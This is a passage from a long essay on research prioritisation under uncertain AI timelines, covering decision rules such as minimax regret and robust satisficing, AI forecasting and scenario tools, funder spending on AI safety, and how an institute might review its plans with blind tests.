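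An option's regret is how much worse it does than the best option would have done in the same scenario. Minimax regret means choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. If the director puts everything into the early project and no AI help comes, the regret is 6. If everything goes into the late project and AI help does come, the regret is 10. With a share *s* on the late project, the two possible regrets are 6 × (1 − *s*) and 10 × *s*. The larger of them is smallest when they are equal, at *s* = 0.375, which means assigning six of the 16 researchers to the late project. The regret is then 3.75 whether or not AI help comes.

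This compromise also ignores the probability of AI help, and adding an option that the director rejects can change which project the director chooses. Suppose the director must choose a single project and a third is proposed, a campaign for an emergency treaty. The campaign is worth 26 if there is no AI help. If AI help arrives, it does 10 points of harm, because it commits governments to a bad draft. Without the campaign, the director would choose the early project, whose largest regret is 6. With the campaign as an option, the largest regret is 16 for the early project, 10 for the late one and 20 for the campaign. The director therefore switches from the early project to the late one, even though the campaign is rejected.

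Ord says that choosing a plan to minimise regret is a common mistake people make about timelines. He mostly means the feeling of regret. People worry they will feel like a "chump" if they spend years on a project that AI suddenly makes obsolete. But a project can be the right choice in expectation and still end up wasted. Ord argues that if a long project would otherwise achieve ten times as much as the alternatives, it is still well worth doing even if the risk of being overtaken by AI halves its expected value.

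### When nobody agrees on the probability

The director might know only that *q* is between 0.3 and 0.9. The expected value of the late project is then between 1.6 and 11.2, while that of the early one is still 10. The director can't rank the two by expected value without deciding how likely each value of *q* is. If all values in the range are equally likely, the average is 0.6 and the late project is worth only 6.4.

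Disagreement about *q* often doesn't affect which project to choose. In this example, a director who puts *q* at 50% and one who puts it at 95% should both choose the early project, because both estimates are above 37.5%. But if the late project were worth 100 without AI help, the two projects would tie at 90%, and the choice would depend on whether Ord or Cotton-Barratt is right about *q*.

Philosophers have proposed several rules for people who can't settle on one probability. One of them, Liberal, which Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) discuss in *Tough enough?*, permits any option that is best on at least one of the plausible probabilities. Here it permits either project, since the late one is best when *q* is between 0.3 and 0.375. Another rule, MaxMinEU, favors the option whose lowest possible expected value is highest. That is the early project, whose lowest value is 10, compared with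 1.6 for the late one. Mogensen and Thorstad object that both rules depend too much on individual probabilities. Under Liberal, a single probability at the edge of the range can justify an option that looks terrible on all the others, while under MaxMinEU only the most pessimistic probability for each option counts.

Engineers and policy analysts often start with a proposed plan and test it against many possible futures, instead of predicting the future and choosing a plan to suit it, as is usual. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, describes a way to improve decisions by using computers to run a large number of these tests, see where the plan fails, and look for a version that fails less badly. The method is meant for what Lempert (2021) calls deep uncertainty, where the people involved don't know, or don't agree on, how likely different futures are or what their actions would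 lead to.

In a study from 2000 that Mogensen and Thorstad describe, David Robalino and Lempert used the method to compare carbon taxes, subsidies for energy-efficient technology, and both together. They simulated the responses of many different people and firms, and used a search program to pick out 1,611 plausible combinations of assumptions. They narrowed the analysis to the five assumptions that mattered most for the decision and measured each policy's regret in each future. Combining taxes and subsidies could do better than taxes alone if people had different preferences and the new technologies either became cheaper at scale or gave users a chance to learn about them.

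Testing the late-stage project in this way would quickly show that it fails if AI help arrives. The director could then ask the researchers to write their results in a form that AI systems could build on. Suppose the revised project is worth 12 without AI help and 6 with it. Its largest regret is 4, compared with 6 for the early project and 10 for the original late one. However, at a *q* of 0.6, its expected value is 8.4, which is better than the original's 6.4 but below the early project's 10.

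People who use the method often aim for "robust satisficing". In *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011), this means deciding what outcome would be good enough and then choosing the option that achieves it in the widest range of circumstances. The choice can depend heavily on the standard the director sets. If an expected value of 10 is good enough, the early project passes for every *q* from 0.3 to 0.9. If the standard is 11, the early project never passes, and the late one passes only when *q* is between 0.3 and 0.3125, which is about 2% of the range. The director would then choose the late project under this rule. Mogensen and Thorstad found no guidance on how to set the standard.

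Mogensen and Thorstad also raise the worry that robust satisficing relies on the probabilities it is supposed to do without. Saying that one range of circumstances is wider than another requires measuring the ranges, which is much like deciding how likely they are. The early project is better for 87.5% of the values of *q* between 0.3 and 0.9 if we measure the range in probabilities, but for 98% of it if we measure it in odds. They suggest that this worry may have an answer. They also point out that nobody has yet been able to observe the long-run results of decisions made with the method.

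Stress tests are more useful to the institute than satisficing. They can reveal a weakness that the researchers can fix, and the director can still use expected value to choose among the improved projects.

### Caution about one's own contribution

Maximin is an extreme form of caution. The philosopher Lara Buchak has defended a more moderate one, called risk-weighted expected utility. A person who follows it starts with the value of the worst outcome and then adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the probability of doing at least that well. If the weight equals the probability, the total is the ordinary expected value. A cautious person might use the square of the probability, so that a 50% chance of an improvement gets a weight of only 25%.

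With that weighting, the late project is worth 16 × (1 − *q*)², which exceeds 10 only if *q* is below about 0.21. So a moderately cautious director would need to be much more confident than an ordinary one that no AI help was coming.

One objection to this rule is that it can lead to different choices depending on whether people decide separately or together. If 100 institutes each faced this choice about an unrelated question, with a 30% chance of AI help for each, a cautious director would value the late project at 16 × 0.7², or about 7.8, and choose the early one. But the 100 late projects together have an expected value of 1,120, compared with 1,000 for the early ones, and with so many projects the actual total is likely to be close to 1,120. A funder who pays for all 100 institutes and follows the same cautious rule would value the late projects at about 1,079 in total and choose them,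 even though each director alone would reject them.

The results also depend on what the director is cautious about. So far, the values have measured only the good the institute does, but AI help would also do a lot of good directly. If it makes the world 100 points better, the world ends up at 110 with the early project and 100 with the late one. Without AI help, the world ends up at 10 with the early project and 16 with the late one. The late project then works like insurance, because it does the most good in the scenario where the world is worse off.

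| Rule | Applied to the institute's own contribution | Applied to the state of the world |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Late project if *q* is below 0.375 | The same |
| Risk-weighted, using squared probabilities | Late project if *q* is below 0.21 | Late project if *q* is below 0.61 |
| Maximin | Early project | Late project |
| Minimax regret | 37.5% of effort on the late project | The same |

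An institute that is cautious about how the world turns out has more reason to choose the late project, because if AI help makes the work redundant, the world is in good shape anyway. This is contrary to the common intuition that a careful institute should avoid work that AI may make redundant. The project is less attractive if the institute is cautious about its own record.

Greaves and colleagues argue that people who want to do good should care about the state of the world, and that wanting to be sure of making a difference themselves can conflict with this. In one of their examples, Catalina can befriend one or both of two political parties before an election, and can later improve the winner's policies if she has befriended that party. If she befriends both, she is sure to have some influence. But if she is worried about how uncertain the country's future is, she has reason to concentrate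 on the party whose victory would be worse for the country.

In another of their examples, if someone does nothing, the world will be worth 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. They can add 10 either way, or add nothing on heads and 21 on tails. The first option leaves the world worth 20 on heads and 10 on tails, and the second leaves it worth 10 on heads and 21 on tails. The second is better for the world, because both options have the same chance of ending at 10 but its higher outcome is 21 instead of 20. Someone who wants to be sure of their own contribution may still choose the first.

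The problem gets worse when several people are each afraid of achieving nothing. Greaves and colleagues describe two people, Rio and Renzo, who can each choose a safe project or a risky one. A safe project saves two lives but does a little harm. A risky project saves either four lives or none, but if both people choose risky projects, exactly one will succeed, so together they are certain to save four lives. Two safe projects also save four lives, but do the harm twice. If Rio and Renzo both fear achieving nothing, they will choose the safe projects, although both would agree that the result is worse.

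One institute could prepare for a world with timely AI help and another for a world without it. One of them would have wasted its time, but together they would have covered both possibilities. If each director instead insists on a project that is certain to matter in either world, the field may get two mediocre projects.

Greaves and colleagues don't conclude that it is wrong to want to make a difference oneself. That desire may come from a wish for a meaningful life, which can be reasonable even though it isn't pure benevolence. They also admit that their argument from cases like Rio and Renzo's isn't conclusive, because someone could deny that a benevolent attitude has to work well when everyone shares it. The most practical objection is that researchers who fear wasting ten years may lose motivation or leave. An institute can reduce that fear by crediting careful work on a scenario that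 didn't happen, which does much less harm than choosing worse projects.

### When assumptions pile up

Many researchers deal with uncertainty by working only on the scenario in which their work would matter. This is sound if the work makes no difference in the other scenarios. For example, someone who writes an evacuation plan should imagine that the volcano is erupting, because that is the only time anyone will use the plan. But when the town compares the plan with other projects, it has to consider how likely an eruption is. The planner also shouldn't start to believe that an eruption is coming just because they are planning for one.

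Considering only one scenario becomes harmful if the work does damage in the others. In his 2017 talk, Cotton-Barratt imagined someone who responds to the possibility of imminent AI by telling everyone that it will definitely arrive within five years. If it took 25 years, people might stop listening to warnings long before it came. Suppose such a campaign has a value of 20 if AI arrives within five years, which has a 20% chance, and −10 otherwise because of lost credibility. Its expected value is 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 10 = −4, but someone who considers only early arrival would value it at 20. Cotton-Barratt therefore recommended that people design most projects with one main scenario in mind but check that they don't make the others worse.

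Several assumptions can also each be reasonable but be very unlikely to all hold together. Suppose a researcher wants to plan how the US government should run a nationalised AI project. They assume that transformative AI will arrive within five years (20% likely), since otherwise other people will have time to write a plan. They assume that the government will take over the leading company (25%), since otherwise nobody will need one. They also assume that officials won't have good AI advice (50%) and that they will use a plan from an outside institute (10%). If each figure takes the earlier assumptions into account, the chance that all four hold is 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.25%. To have the same expected value as a plan that somebody was certain to use, this one would have to be 400 times as valuable when used.

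The researcher could defend every step as a way to focus on the cases where the work matters. But it would be a mistake to judge the plan by its value in the final scenario without considering how likely that scenario has become.

These probabilities also depend on how the assumptions fit together. A secret breakthrough at one company could both make AI arrive soon and leave officials without access to good AI advice, so the two together may be more likely than they seem. Other assumptions conflict. A full theory of how to divide up the stars might matter most if superintelligence has made them reachable but AI still can't give good advice on sharing them. Each condition might have a 50% chance on its own, but both will rarely be true at once, so their combined chance is well below the 25% it would be if they were independent.

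Planners can look for what Mogensen and Thorstad call "load-bearing assumptions", which would make a plan fail if they were false. The idea comes from assumption-based planning, an older technique that Lempert's method builds on. For each one, they can ask how much more valuable the plan becomes by relying on it. If an assumption has a 25% chance of being true, and there is a version of the plan that doesn't need it, relying on it is worthwhile only if that makes the plan more than four times as valuable when the assumption is true.

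The plan for a nationalised project probably fails that test. If the researcher rewrote it for whoever ends up in charge, whether a government or a company, it would no longer depend on the government taking over. If the other probabilities stayed the same, the chance that somebody uses it would rise from 0.25% to 1%. Even if the general version were only half as useful to its readers, it would be worth twice as much in expectation.

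## What do these bets look like in practice?

A planner who expects good AI strategic analysis to arrive before anyone needs it can do more than leave questions for it. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) recommends that people who work on existential risk speed up the most helpful AI applications, plan for a world in which thinking is cheap and plentiful, and get ready to help with automation. It suggests that perhaps 30% of the field should already be focusing on this, and that the share could easily pass half by the time the applications matter a great deal. At the institute, 30% would be about five of the 16 researchers.

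### Bringing useful tools forward

Companies will build the most profitable tools soon after they become possible, so an outside group may bring those forward by only a few weeks or months. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think such a group could bring forward tools that have less commercial appeal, or that few people have thought of, by many months or even years.

Getting AI help even slightly earlier can be useful. Suppose 40 strategic questions need answers by dates spread evenly over the next ten years. Getting AI help three months earlier would, on average, bring it in time for one more question. If an intelligence explosion packed the same 40 dates into two years, getting help three months earlier would bring it in time for five more.

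The institute could start with its own records. Published reports show only finished work, so Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest that researchers also save and share their working notes and conversations, which developers can use to train models. A reliable way to grade the work may help even more, because developers can train a model to score well. Other groups could write software that helps existing models do a particular job. The next model might make that software obsolete, but it would still be worth writing if it helped during a critical few months.

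Officials might refuse a good AI tool because it is awkward to use, because they have never heard of its maker or because it would expose private data. A single group can work on any of these problems without asking permission, whereas delaying a dangerous application often requires many people to agree.

Within their own organisations, researchers should begin with tasks that come up often, have clear inputs and outputs, and are feasible for AI. For example, they could start with summarising each new law on automated government decisions rather than deciding who should count as a party to an agreement about distant star systems.

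Faster analysis by AI would also change which projects are worth attempting. Suppose the director wants to know how 50 possible coalitions of governments would react to each of 500 draft treaties. At an hour per assessment, the whole staff would need about nine months. AI might do it in a day, so the institute could plan a study that would be impractical now. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also imagine a database that checks how each new piece of information affects a group's beliefs and marks the conclusions that need rethinking.

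### Forecasts, scenarios and public intelligence

Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describes three tools for strategic analysis. People have made the most progress on the first, a forecasting tool that works like a search engine. Someone might ask how good British AI will be in two years. The tool would turn this into several questions with definite answers, look for similar cases in the past, estimate the probabilities and explain how its questions differ from what the user may have meant.

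In February, Forethought considered existing AI forecasters comparable to strong human ones. By October, one person whose comments Chen collected called AI "superhuman at forecasting". Developers have entered AI forecasters in a Metaculus competition, and several benchmarks now measure the accuracy of AI forecasts.

Forecasting has an advantage over most strategic work because researchers can eventually check forecasts against what happened. Under one common scoring rule, the Brier score, the penalty is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a penalty of 0.21 if they say 70%, and 0.25 if they say 90%. Developers can therefore train a model to reduce its penalty without teaching it to exaggerate its confidence.

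A forecast may be accurate and still not help people decide what to do. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning gives the example of a candidate whose chance of winning an election rises from 45% to 60%, which most people can't act on. A forecast of emissions under a particular carbon tax is more helpful. For the checks question, officials would want to know how many wrongful decisions people would overturn on appeal if AI made the first ruling, compared with if it only advised. Forethought adds that past cases often help least with the most important questions.

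The second tool would produce scenarios on demand. A user describes a situation and a possible action, and the tool runs hundreds of simulations in which AI systems play the main people and organisations. Another AI system decides what happens after each move. The tool then reports the common outcomes and the points where a small change would have made a large difference.

Today's models can do a basic version of this, but nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until 2030. Running more simulations doesn't solve the problem, because if the referee always assumes that governments keep their promises, treaties will hold in every one. Forethought suggests testing the method on past events, using models trained only on information from before those events.

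When it wrote its request, Coefficient Giving doubted that existing models could play a coherent war game in real time. *AI as Strategist* (2026) reports experiments in which AI agents did act as strategists. The results suggest that agents may in future trade dozens of moves a day, and that even models aware of the risk of escalation can drift towards conflict. The experiments show how AI might behave as a player, but they don't show that its scenarios help people plan.

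The third tool would automate open-source intelligence, the analysis of publicly available information. Someone reading about a politician's announcement could click on it and get a page on the politician's likely incentives, with the evidence for each. Forethought would start with one subject, such as frontier technology, and ask experienced analysts which parts of their work to automate.

This may be harder for AI than forecasting. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, lists articles titled "Claude can miss the motives of politicians" and "AI takes people at their word" on its *Publications* page. Both are serious weaknesses in an analyst whose job is to work out what people are really doing. Models improve quickly, but developers have much less to train on here because public information often doesn't show which explanation is right. Politicians and companies would also have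 more reason to choose carefully what they reveal.

### Poor advice, misuse and mistrust

Strategic advice can be persuasive without being good. JumpLeap, a newsletter on corporate strategy, cites a *Harvard Business Review* article that calls language models' advice "trendslop", and describes it as confident and polished but no better than an intern could write in an afternoon.

Overconfident advice can do more harm than no advice. The permanent charter on space resources would be worth 100 if it is sound and −60 if it is flawed. If an AI system estimates a 60% chance that it is sound, signing seems to be worth 36. But if the true chance is 30%, signing is worth −12. Forethought therefore wants developers to track where their tools do well and badly, and to publish the results.

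Good advice can also help people who would misuse it. A would-be autocrat could use an analysis meant to show a parliament which checks on state power will stop working to find and exploit the weak ones. An institute could reduce this danger by sharing its list of weaknesses, before publishing it, with the officials who can fix them. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt warn that tools for coordination could help a small group seize power, and that tools for making binding commitments could make threats more credible.

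If more computing power produces better foresight, rich governments and companies will have the advantage. Forethought's best guess is that tools for strategic analysis would still do more good than harm, especially if many people can use them, but it says people should revisit this judgement.

Tools may also go unused. Forethought expects the main users to be governments, companies and other organisations, where someone has to risk their reputation to propose a new tool. A good track record may not be enough to persuade their colleagues. Coefficient Giving notes that decision-makers often want to understand the reasoning behind a forecast, so it wanted to fund tools that explain forecasts as well as make them.

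Some reluctance is justified. The Forethought newsletter reader who valued scenario planning for getting people to think together also worried that senior officials would lose the skill if AI did it for them. Many British civil servants are trained in these methods, and a government might stop paying for the training. People with unwritten knowledge would no longer take part, and AI might give officials four options when they could have thought of a fifth. It might be better for AI to prepare the background and play the opposing side while officials make their own moves.

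AI may have plenty of room to improve executives' strategy, though. *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* points out that most executives spend less than a fifth of their time on high-level strategy and probably didn't get their jobs through exceptional strategic insight. AI might therefore be able to help with strategy long before it could do the rest of their work.

### Should strategy groups still do strategy?

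If AI will eventually do most strategy research, perhaps today's researchers should concentrate on handing that work over to it. A commenter on *Which questions can't we punt?* wondered whether Forethought should do any strategy research itself or just try very hard to make the handover go well. The commenter added that the two might not differ much in practice, because doing a lot of strategy research could be the best way to produce training data.

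A group that only wrote instructions and marking criteria would gradually get worse at recognizing good work, and might not notice that its criteria reward the wrong things. It would also neglect questions that can't wait for the AI systems of 2031, such as the checks question governments face, however good its instructions for those systems were.

The institute could do both by keeping better records of its research. Suppose this takes a tenth of everyone's time. With logarithmic returns, the records are worthwhile for a question with a 90% chance of timely AI help if they make the later AI work at least 1.2% more productive. At a 50% chance, the gain would have to be about 11%. For the checks question, the records would take time and bring no benefit before the need date.

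Researchers should document their late-stage work thoroughly, but document their most urgent work only if doing so takes little effort. The useful records are the ones an AI system couldn't reconstruct from the final report, such as why the team abandoned its first approach or which objection changed everyone's mind.

### Matching the bet to the person

Two people with the same forecast can sensibly prepare for different dates. Someone who works on safety at a leading AI company, or an official with authority over AI policy, can influence a decision next month but might not be in that job in 2035. A high-school student can do very little before 2029 but could have an important job by the late 2030s, so it makes sense for the student to study and for the other two to act now.

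The kind of work also matters. A company can change its internal safety rules quickly, but building expertise in a country with hardly any AI policy may take years.

Organisations can divide the work in the same way. Coefficient Giving has a team, led by Claire Zabel, that looks for projects that would be especially helpful if transformative AI arrives soon. Its other AI teams each cover a subject and hedge across different arrival dates. This lets one team plan thoroughly around a single assumption without committing the whole organisation to it.

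An author can make the opposite bet by writing a book. In his essay for Forethought, Ord estimates that a new book keeps 80% of its value even though it takes about five years to have an effect. He once doubted that there was time for *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, but now considers it one of the best things he has done. He often meets people working on these risks who say it inspired them.

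That estimate predates METR's reports of November 2026. If their evidence is three times as likely in worlds where transformative AI arrives within five years as in other worlds, the chance of early arrival rises from 20% to 43%, and a new book keeps 57% of its value. If it is ten times as likely, the chance rises to 71% and the book keeps 29%. A book that would do twice as much good as the author's best alternative before this discount is still worth writing in the first case but not the second.

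AI might speed up the writing, but it can't do much about the time readers take to absorb an unfamiliar idea. However, the author doesn't have to commit to all five years at once. Someone who spends six months on a proposal can reassess the state of AI before starting the first chapter.

Other slow projects have succeeded within a decade. When Ord first met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance, and Ord didn't know what the term meant. Hundreds of people now work in the field, and governments compete for them.

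### What funders say and what they fund

Large funders are spending faster. According to *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety, security and related fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August alone, it committed about as much as in all of the previous year.

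One reason is that transformative AI may arrive within a few years, though Coefficient Giving thinks most of its grants would be worthwhile even if it takes longer. Another is that it expects a lot of new money from other donors. Organisations need time to hire people and make plans, so Coefficient Giving thinks money they receive now is worth more than money that arrives in two years. Carol N makes a similar argument against saving for AI labour.

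Coefficient Giving has also reduced the delays that worried Cotra. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the lead investigator. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient Giving agreed to give $10 million to help him set up an AI safety institute.

Its main donors, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, seem to be making a similar bet with their fortune. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that they are approaching a "spend-down rate", a pace of giving that would eventually use up their money. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* announces a smaller bet on the expected wave of donations. The fund will give money quickly to young organisations and accept that some will fail, so that the field has organisations to fund when larger sums arrive.

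Nobody knows how large those sums will be. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) cites an estimate that the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion in philanthropic assets. Giving away a tenth of that each year would come to nearly $40 billion. But Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith he had "basically no idea" what to expect, because the money belongs to many people who will make their own decisions.

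These statements show how much funders want to spend, but they don't reliably predict how funders will divide the money. When Coefficient Giving renewed its support for GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, it expected those charities to receive a little over 10% of its giving in 2026. By September, The Next Web was reporting that they would get $1 billion, or about half. That share is four or five times what Coefficient Giving had expected, though it described the increase as a one-off.

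The totals are also hard to compare. Berger expected Coefficient Giving to give away $2 billion this year, but the $1 billion for GiveWell's charities, the $1 billion or more for AI and over $150 million for biosecurity already add up to more than that. This may be partly because a commitment can cover several years. Epoch AI's latest grant, for example, is $68 million over three years.

None of these figures shows how much money is going to bets on early or late arrival. Coefficient Giving's announcement doesn't give a budget for Zabel's team, and much of the other teams' work could be useful whenever AI arrives. To estimate the split, an outsider would have to go through the grants one by one and guess when each is likely to be useful.

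A funder may also give an area a small share of its money because nobody was available to do the work, not because it thought the area unimportant. According to *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, funders receive no promising applications for most of the activities they would like to support. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* says that a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably distribute more than $30 million in their first year, and that without them the money would usually sit in an account.

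Spending on AI tools for strategy appears to be far below the 30% that Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt recommended. Coefficient Giving planned to spend $8 million to $10 million on its request for proposals for forecasting and reasoning tools, which is at most 1% of what it now expects to commit to AI this year. In February 2026 it announced that it was closing its forecasting fund and would probably support fewer of the proposals than planned. Other programmes may pay for similar tools, so the total could be higher.

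Forethought's own plans are also inconclusive. In its fundraising appeal on Manifund, it listed its likely research topics for 2026, including the character of AI systems, AI-enabled coups, deals with AIs and the potential for work on space governance. The list didn't include automating strategy research, but Forethought published its sketches of AI tools soon afterwards.

Vaintrob and her co-authors would postpone many questions about two of the topics, deals and space. Working on these topics now may still be consistent with their view, because they make exceptions for scoping work and for anything that could matter early. For example, a November episode of the podcast in Forethought's *ForeWord* (2026) newsletter discusses whether the United States could use its lead in rocket launches to shut rivals out of space, which could matter long before interstellar travel. A list of topics doesn't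 show how much time researchers spend on each, or whether they are working on the urgent parts.

### Reviewing the plan

A critic on Manifund asked Forethought what evidence would convince it that a major part of its research agenda was wrong. Every group that bets on an assumption should be able to answer that question, preferably before the evidence arrives.

When the institute postpones a question, it is still worth making the brief first attempt that Vaintrob and her co-authors recommend and writing down the result. The institute might spend two weeks on a short paper that gives a provisional answer, estimates when the answer will be needed, and lists the events that would make the question urgent. If a government then asks for advice unexpectedly, the staff won't have to start from nothing.

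The director should also schedule a yearly review of the whole plan and let a few important signals trigger an earlier one. New AI models come out every few weeks, and an institute that reconsidered its priorities after each release would struggle to finish anything.

| Signal | Chance of timely AI help | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| AI reports beat staff reports in blind tests | Rises | Move people from late-stage answers to early-stage questions |
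| AI companies keep their best models to themselves for six months | Falls for outside groups | Do more of the work without AI and press for access |
| Officials start to use AI analysis in real decisions | Rises | Spend less on persuading them and more on checking the analysis |
| A government proposes rules for other star systems | Falls, because the need date is closer | Reopen the space question immediately |

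In a blind test, staff and AI should get the same instructions and background material, and an editor should remove differences in style that reveal who wrote each report. The judges should be people, since Epoch AI found that models prefer their own work, and they should come from outside the institute. They also need time to check the arguments, or the test will mostly measure how persuasive the reports are.

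The number of reports matters too. If AI and staff are equally good, AI has a 17% chance of winning at least seven out of ten comparisons, but only a 2% chance of winning at least 15 out of 20.

Suppose the director has two equally important questions for the next two years. AI help will certainly come too late for the first, but the director thinks it has a 70% chance of coming in time for the second, the space question. Under the share rule, the first question gets 12.3 of the 16 researchers in 2027, and the space question gets 3.7.

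The director also decides in advance how to interpret a blind test at the end of 2027. AI passes if it wins at least 15 of 20 comparisons. The director thinks AI has a 60% chance of passing if AI help will arrive in time for the space question, and a 20% chance if it won't.

| Result at the end of 2027 | Chance of timely AI help | Researchers on the first question in 2028 | Researchers on the space question in 2028 |
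|---|---|---|---|
| AI passes | 88% | 16 | 0 |
| AI fails | 54% | 9.6 | 6.4 |

The staffing changes more than the probabilities do, because the work done in 2027 counts toward the total for both years. If AI passes, the space question has already had about as much work as it should get over the two years, so everyone can move to the first question. If AI fails, the space question has had too little work and needs extra people to catch up. In practice, the director might move people more gradually, since people lose time whenever they change subjects.

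The director can also check the original estimate against the two revised probabilities. AI has a 48% chance of passing the test, and weighting each revised probability by the chance of its result gives an average of 70%, which matches the original estimate. A director who expects next year's review to raise the estimate on average should raise it now.
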